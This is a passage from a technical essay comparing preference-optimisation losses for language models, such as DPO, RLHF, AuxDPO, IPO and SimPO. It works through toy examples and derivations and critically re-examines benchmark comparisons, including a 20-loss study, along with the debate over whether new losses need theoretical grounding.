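In the third row, training on perfectly accurate labels makes the model worse than it was before and reverses its preference between A and B. RLHF avoids this because a separate reward model can learn all three rewards, and RLHF then finds the best value for the policy's single parameter given those rewards. A reward model with the same limitation as the policy would have the same problem.

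The example doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' proof that global coverage is sufficient. Their theorem assumes a small reward error on the data, which a one-parameter model can't achieve here.

### Extra variables in the loss

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra variable $\delta$, so the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m+\delta_w-\delta_l)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac1{2n}\sum\big(\delta_w\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)+\delta_l\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big\|^2,$$

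with the first term averaged over the $n$ pairs. Without the penalty, the extra variables could fit the labels alone and the model would learn nothing. The penalty restricts them to changes in the reward that leave the RLHF solution where it is, at least to first order.

In the example, the log-probabilities of A, B and C have gradients of 1, −1 and 0 at the start, so the restriction is $\delta_A=\delta_B$. The true gap between A and B must then come from the policy, which gives $2\beta\theta=1$. At $\beta=1$, AuxDPO ends at $\theta=0.5$ with an average reward of 1.20. This result no longer depends on the pair counts, and holds even if 90% of the pairs compare B with C. The reward is still below RLHF's 1.42 because the theory is accurate only for large $\beta$.

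The argument is harder to apply to a full-sized network. A model with billions of parameters has far more of them than the dataset has responses, so the gradients are usually linearly independent. Only $\delta=0$ then satisfies the restriction exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The implementation for large models enforces the restriction loosely within each batch and keeps $\delta$ away from zero, so its behaviour depends on a heuristic. With small adapters, AuxDPO can enforce the restriction exactly.

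For one test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. They also trained it on MMLU-Pro questions and tested it on held-out ones.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The starting model scored 25.4%. AuxDPO's lead is large. In further tests, the lead was especially clear when training could change only the last layer or a small adapter, which fits the theory. However, IPO ranked MMLU-Pro answers better than AuxDPO with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback.

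### When training settings act as limits

A network that can represent the best policy, $\pi^*$, may still not reach it if developers stop training early, use weight decay to keep parameters small, or update only part of the network. Each of these restricts training to a smaller set of policies, where DPO and RLHF are generally no longer equivalent. With an accurate reward, RLHF finds the policy in the set with the lowest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. DPO finds the one that best fits the pairwise preferences, weighted by how often each pair occurs. These are certain to be the same policy only if the set contains $\pi^*$.

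Early stopping gives a simple illustration. Keep the rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference model and $\beta=1$, but give each response its own logit, so that the model can represent any policy. Suppose again that 90% of the pairs compare B with C and the rest are split evenly. One gradient step of size 1 changes the logits by:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.03 | +0.20 | −0.23 |
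| RLHF with the correct reward | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

If training stops here, DPO has raised B's probability the most, although A is the best response. With enough training, both methods reach the same policy, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. But developers often have good reason to stop DPO early, as in the summarisation test by Agarwal and colleagues.

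## Does a loss need a theory? The arguments and the controlled comparisons

Developers often stop training before a loss reaches its minimum, so even a complete derivation may describe a policy that training does not produce. Some researchers still treat a derivation as the only safe basis for changing a loss. Others try a change and keep it if benchmark scores go up. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether differences between losses show up in benchmark scores, and experiments can settle some of these.

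### Arguments for a derivation

Yan and colleagues argue that purely empirical attempts to improve DPO "are likely to face inefficiencies" unless researchers understand why it makes chosen responses less likely. A developer who doesn't know why a change helped on one dataset will be surprised if it fails on the next.

Yan and colleagues' own example is their explanation for other researchers' finding that DPO works better on responses sampled from the model in training than on responses from elsewhere. They reason that a rejected response the model wrote itself starts out fairly likely, so training takes longer to push it to the very low probabilities where they think the problems arise. Results from their toy network fit this explanation. When chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, the best response climbed to about 0.6 and little probability moved to unseen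 responses. The problems were worse when one or both started at 0.02.

However, a faulty theory can also waste effort by sending people in the wrong direction. Yan and colleagues' analysis includes the flawed argument that the rejected response's gradient dominates, which Wang and colleagues also gave as a reason for LPO. Such a theory may be harder to abandon than a heuristic because it looks like knowledge.

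*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes a different argument, based on the weakness of benchmarks. It objects that papers usually compare a carefully tuned new method with a baseline at its default settings. Ahrabian and colleagues instead tuned all the methods over a wide grid, using about 86,000 GPU-hours. They trained Phi-3 Medium on safety data with DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length, and used a reward model to judge the results.

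With each method at its best settings, DPO's responses beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time and lost 51.1%. With settings at the 75th percentile of each grid, DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%. SimPO's advantage in this test was therefore mostly that it is easier to tune. That helps anyone who can do only a few runs, but it won't show up in a paper that reports only the best run of each method.

If small gains depend this much on tuning, a benchmark score is weak evidence that a new loss is better. But this also applies to a loss derived from theory, which still needs evidence that it works. The argument therefore supports better experiments more directly than derivations.

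Zhou and colleagues give a more constructive reason. They think it is risky for methods that shape widely used systems to drop models of human choice altogether, and they point out that such models can influence how researchers design experiments with people. For example, their model allows for people declining to choose, which gives developers a reason to offer that option and record how often people take it.

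A derivation can also indicate where a method is likely to fail. Chi-squared preference optimisation, for example, did badly on preference pairs from other models, which its guarantee doesn't cover. A developer would have learned more from the assumptions behind that guarantee than from the average score alone.

### Arguments against needing one

The usual objection to relying on theory is that real training breaks the theorems' conditions, and theorists raise it against each other too. Yan and colleagues object that a proof that the policies minimising PPO's loss are a subset of those minimising DPO's considers only the end of training, not how the policy gets there.

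In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained small models with 20 preference losses, and training looked broken for three of them. SPPO's loss climbed to 84, Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45, and BetaDPO was extremely unstable. On the test that followed, BetaDPO scored below DPO, but SPPO and Cal-DPO scored above it, so closeness to a minimum doesn't explain those two methods' good results.

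Theories of training dynamics, such as the work on gradient entanglement, avoid this objection because they describe individual steps. But correct statements about single steps, however many, don't amount to a statement about the final model.

Another objection is that useful changes often come before their explanation. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of DPO that the developers of Llama added a likelihood term for the chosen response to stabilise training and keep that response probable. A different group derived such a term from an adversarial formulation, and presented the derivation as an explanation of something people were already doing. Anyone who had waited for the theorem would have trained without a helpful term.

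An explanation written to fit a known result hasn't yet passed a test, so it should count for less than one that predicted the result, though it may still be true.

Finally, a sufficiently flexible framework can justify almost anything. Zhou and colleagues come close to conceding this while arguing for first principles. Their main result allows any admissible loss to be paired with any of their choice models, and they conclude that there is "absolutely no need" to tie an algorithm to a particular one. They present this as freedom for designers, but a sceptic can read it as a reason to ignore the choice model. The framework excludes some losses, but it can't be used to predict which of the many it admits will train a better model.

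From the 20 losses, Li draws the more radical conclusion that the choice of loss hardly matters. If that's right, neither heuristic nor derived changes are worth much effort. Li compares this to research on image generators in the 2010s, when a controlled study found that most variants of generative adversarial networks didn't clearly outperform the original.

### Twenty losses on the same data

Li's comparison used Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from model-generated answers to the training problems in GSM8K, a school-level maths benchmark, and the test set was GSM8K's 1,319 held-out problems. Each of the 20 losses had five runs with different random seeds, all using the same code, learning rate and number of training passes. The table shows some of the results.

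| Loss | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.72% | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| Hinge | 49.87% | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
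| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response with a penalty based on the odds of the two responses, and has no reference model. (Li uses the abbreviation DPOP and never spells it out, but the date of 2024 suggests DPO-Positive.)

With 19 comparisons against DPO, about one p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. Li therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.0026. Only SimPO's result passes, and it did worse than DPO. SimPO is also the only one to pass a less strict correction that controls the share of false discoveries.

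Li's SimPO result is weak evidence about SimPO. Li states that each variant ran with its published default settings, but the settings listed for SimPO are $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, whereas the SimPO paper recommends a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. The offset per token is $\gamma/\beta$, so Li's version had a target margin of 5 per token instead of the recommended 0.2 to 0.75. With $\beta$ this small, the weight on a pair also falls only from 0.62 at a margin of zero to 0.50 at a margin of 5. The loss is therefore nearly linear, and there is no reference model to limit how far the policy moves.

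### Why five seeds can't show that the losses are equal

Li writes that the design has an 80% chance of detecting effects of at least 1 percentage point, or 0.8 standard deviations. This can't be right, because ORPO's lead was 2.48 standard deviations and still missed the threshold. If the standard deviation between runs is about 2.2 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points. At the corrected threshold, that difference has to exceed about 6 points to count as significant. A true effect of 0.8 standard deviations would reach significance only about 2% of the time, and an 80% chance would require a true difference of about 7.5 points.

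Finding no significant gain therefore doesn't show that there was none. For ORPO, the uncorrected 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. That interval is too favourable to ORPO, which ranked best of 19 partly by luck, but it doesn't support Li's summary that the choice of loss is worth about 1 point.

A larger test would be feasible. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% probability would take about 40 seeds per loss, or 800 runs. At the training speed Li reports, these runs would take around 240 GPU-hours, about as much as the whole study used.

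Li discovered that a bug had given every run the same data order, whatever its seed. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five seeds gave identical final loss values. The accuracies still varied between seeds, and Li doesn't explain why, so it isn't clear what the standard deviations in the table measure.

After fixing the bug, Li repeated five methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO run scored higher than every DPO run. Three seeds are few, but this is better evidence of a difference between two losses than anything in the larger comparison, and it is evidence against the study's headline claim.

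### Rankings at other sizes and on other tests

Li also trained a smaller set of methods at four model sizes. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The fine-tuning row shows results for ordinary training on correct solutions, with no rejected responses.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
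| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO goes from last place to first, which Li describes as a complete reversal caused by scale. Answer format explains much of the change, as Li partly acknowledges. These scores count an answer only if it appears in a fixed format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scores 10.7% under this rule and 62.9% when other formats count. The more flexible rule also changes the order at 7 billion parameters. DPO comes first with 85.0%, IPO scores 83.1%, and SimPO, at 81.0%, beats only ordinary fine-tuning.

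The advice to test a loss at the model size one intends to use still seems sound. The evidence for a law about scale is weak, particularly because training updated only a small adapter in the largest models and the seed bug affected their repeated runs.

Li attributes about 50 points to model size and about 1 to the loss. But the smallest and largest models already differ by 56 points before any preference training. The comparison therefore shows that larger models are better at maths, which people who design losses already accept.

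The methods were nearly indistinguishable on tests other than GSM8K. Five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Sampling error on that many problems is about 0.6 points per score, so the methods' order on MATH is uninformative. All the training problems came from GSM8K, so any advantage of one loss over another was unlikely to appear on other tests.

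Older comparisons disagree about which loss is best. In *Preference Optimization on Reasoning Traces* (2024), Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid trained Falcon2-11B on individual steps of GSM8K solutions and made the rejected steps by replacing digits at random. With each method tuned separately, DPO reached 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, 54.6%. In another experiment, a weaker model wrote the rejected steps. Some of those steps may have been correct, but robust DPO didn't improve the results.

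For their survey, Liu and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and averaged their scores on six tests of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. The table shows these comparisons, with scores in percent. Only scores within a row are comparable.

| Comparison | DPO | IPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 49.8 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| Li, 7 billion, GSM8K | 83.9 | 81.4 | – | 85.8 |
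| Lahlou and colleagues, 11 billion, GSM8K | 58.9 | 56.4 | 55.4 | – |
| Survey, Mistral-7B-Base | 26.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 26.4 |
| Survey, Llama-3-8B-Base | 33.9 | 34.4 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Survey, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.2 | 34.0 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| Survey, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.2 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 |

ORPO has the highest score of the four losses in two rows and the lowest in three. Its large lead on Mistral-7B-Base comes mostly from one test of instruction following, where it scored 28.4% and DPO 11.1%. (The survey's text says that ORPO had the best average on both base models, but its own table gives first place on Llama-3-8B-Base to SLiC, with 35.1%.)

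The survey uses the training set-ups from the SimPO paper, where SimPO clearly beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but on these six tests the advantage disappears. The two instruct models averaged 34.9% and 38.6% before preference training, and most of the losses did not improve on those scores. The training may still have produced responses that a judge would prefer, which is what AlpacaEval 2 measures, because these tests mostly check whether an answer is correct.

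### When β also changes the step size

Comparing losses fairly takes more than giving them all the same settings. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, published in August 2026, Kruzhilov shows that $\beta$ both determines how quickly DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows and multiplies the whole gradient. With plain gradient descent, halving $\beta$ therefore halves the first step, just as halving the learning rate would. In Kruzhilov's runs, the initial gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

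This upsets the usual belief that a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. Suppose that training effectively stops on a pair once the slope of its loss falls below some small tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)=\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$m=\frac1\beta\log\!\Big(\frac\beta\tau-1\Big)\qquad\text{for }\beta>2\tau.$$

If $\beta$ is at most $2\tau$, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the model doesn't move. Above that, the margin rises to a peak at $\beta\approx4.6\,\tau$ and then falls. Kruzhilov estimates $\tau$ at about 0.0006 for one set-up, which gives:

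| $\beta$ | Margin at which updates stop |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 |
| 0.01 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 51 |

Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model follow this shape. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at $\beta=0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, and the model barely changed at the smallest values of $\beta$. Estimating $\tau$ from the same runs and having to fit a separate scale for the predicted margins both weaken this evidence.

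The loss may not show the difference, because it depends only on the product $\beta m$, so a run with twice the $\beta$ and half the margin has the same loss. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared $\beta=0.01$ at a learning rate of 0.001 with $\beta=0.02$ at half that rate. The validation losses were almost identical, but one model had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. A developer choosing $\beta$ by validation loss would have no reason to prefer either run.

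The confound can be much larger in comparisons between losses. At a margin of zero, DPO's slope is $-\beta/2$ and the slope of IPO's squared loss is $-1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ for both, IPO starts with a gradient 200 times as large as DPO's. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 makes DPO's initial gradient five times larger and IPO's five times smaller. A table of each loss's results at different values of $\beta$ may therefore partly reflect sensitivity to the learning rate.

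AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, masks much of this because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Multiplying the loss by a constant therefore has little effect, although the suppression at very small $\beta$ still occurs. Li used AdamW, as did Lahlou and colleagues, so a difference in gradient size probably doesn't explain their results. But Li gave every loss the same learning rate, and the best rate can still depend on how a loss behaves at large margins.

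Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide DPO's loss by $\beta$ and subtract a constant:

$$\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}.$$

The new loss has the same minimum as DPO's, and its slope at zero is always $-\tfrac12$. Under plain gradient descent, it should behave exactly like DPO if one multiplies the learning rate by $\beta$, and the measured curves matched closely. Kruzhilov claims only that it makes tuning and monitoring easier, not that it trains better models. In eight paired runs, test scores didn't differ significantly, though eight pairs couldn't rule out a small difference.

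### Whether theory predicted any of the results

The error bound of Agarwal and colleagues favours the squared loss, and in their summarisation test the squared loss stayed stable while the logistic loss collapsed. The table of comparisons doesn't show a similar advantage for IPO, which uses the squared loss, over DPO, which uses the logistic loss. IPO is ahead in two rows, behind in four and level in one, and most of the gaps are small.

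The theorem limits how far a policy can be from an ideal policy that depends on the loss. It doesn't show which ideal policy is better at maths, so strictly it implies no prediction about those rows. The squared loss's advantage under the theorem should also matter most in long runs, where DPO's margins become large, and most of these runs were short.

Theory might even explain why DPO did well in the test by Lahlou and colleagues. IPO's designers worried about labels that look unanimous although people disagree. When the rejected step contains a randomly corrupted digit, people have no reason to disagree about the label, so in principle an unlimited margin does no harm. This explanation may be correct, but it was constructed for this discussion after the result was known, which is exactly what sceptics complain about.

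Li's table contains a more suggestive pattern. The work on likelihood displacement implies that losses that keep the likelihood of the chosen response from falling should help when that response is known to be good, such as a correct solution. ORPO, DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and Contrastive Preference Optimization all do this in some way, and all four scored above DPO, by 3.0 points on average. Li found no pattern among families of losses, but grouped them by other features, such as whether they use a reference model.

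This grouping is also post hoc, and Anchored Preference Optimization, which scored 1.7 points below DPO, may be an exception. It has two forms, one that raises the chosen response's probability and one that lowers both responses' probabilities, and Li doesn't say which one the runs used. ORPO's poor result with Falcon2-11B is also evidence against the idea. Still, a new experiment could test this hypothesis, unlike the vague claim that some losses beat others.

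So far, theory has successfully predicted the quantities it describes, but it has predicted benchmark results poorly. Gradient sizes scaled with $\beta$ as the algebra required, and CHES scores, computed before training, identified the pairs on which chosen responses would lose probability.

### Losses found by search

If explanations come late anyway, a computer might as well look for losses. Lu, Holt, Fanconi and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024). They asked GPT-4 to propose a loss in code, trained a model with it, reported the MT-Bench score back to GPT-4 and asked for another. The loss they singled out, DiscoPOP, blends the logistic and exponential curves. With $v=\beta m$ and $\tau=0.05$ (here a fixed setting, not Kruzhilov's tolerance), it is

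$$\big(1-\sigma(v/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-v})+\sigma(v/\tau)\,e^{-v}.$$

They reported that it also worked well on tasks that the search hadn't used.

It is hard to imagine anyone deriving this loss. At $v=0$, where every pair starts, its slope is $+0.78$, compared with $-0.5$ for DPO, so a gradient step on a new pair lowers the margin instead of raising it. The slope is positive from about $v=-0.12$ to $v=0.07$ and negative on both sides, so a margin can get stuck at the lower end. At $\beta=0.05$ this range covers margins from −2.4 to 1.4, which is presumably narrow enough for a few noisy updates to carry a margin across.

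Tang and colleagues require a loss to slope downwards at a margin of zero, so anyone applying their theory would have rejected DiscoPOP before training with it. DiscoPOP's success is some evidence that such conditions are too strict, but a search that keeps the best of many candidates on a noisy benchmark will favour those that scored well by chance. The theory is useful here as a quick check, even if it couldn't have produced the loss, because a developer who knew about the slope would at least look at how many margins had got stuck.

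### What developers chose

Reports on open models from 2024 and 2025 suggest that their developers mostly chose losses by testing them. Meta's Llama 3 team used DPO with the added likelihood term, and preferred DPO to PPO because it needed less computation and did better on instruction following. The Tülu 3 team chose length-normalised DPO after comparing it with plain DPO, SimPO and PPO. Hugging Face used Anchored Preference Optimization for SmolLM 3, citing its stability and higher scores in internal tests.

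Each of these choices modifies DPO or adds to it, so the original derivation had some influence on what developers tried. But they didn't use it to decide which modification to keep. The Tülu 3 team adopted length normalisation because the model scored better with it, although it breaks the step in which $Z(x)$ cancels.
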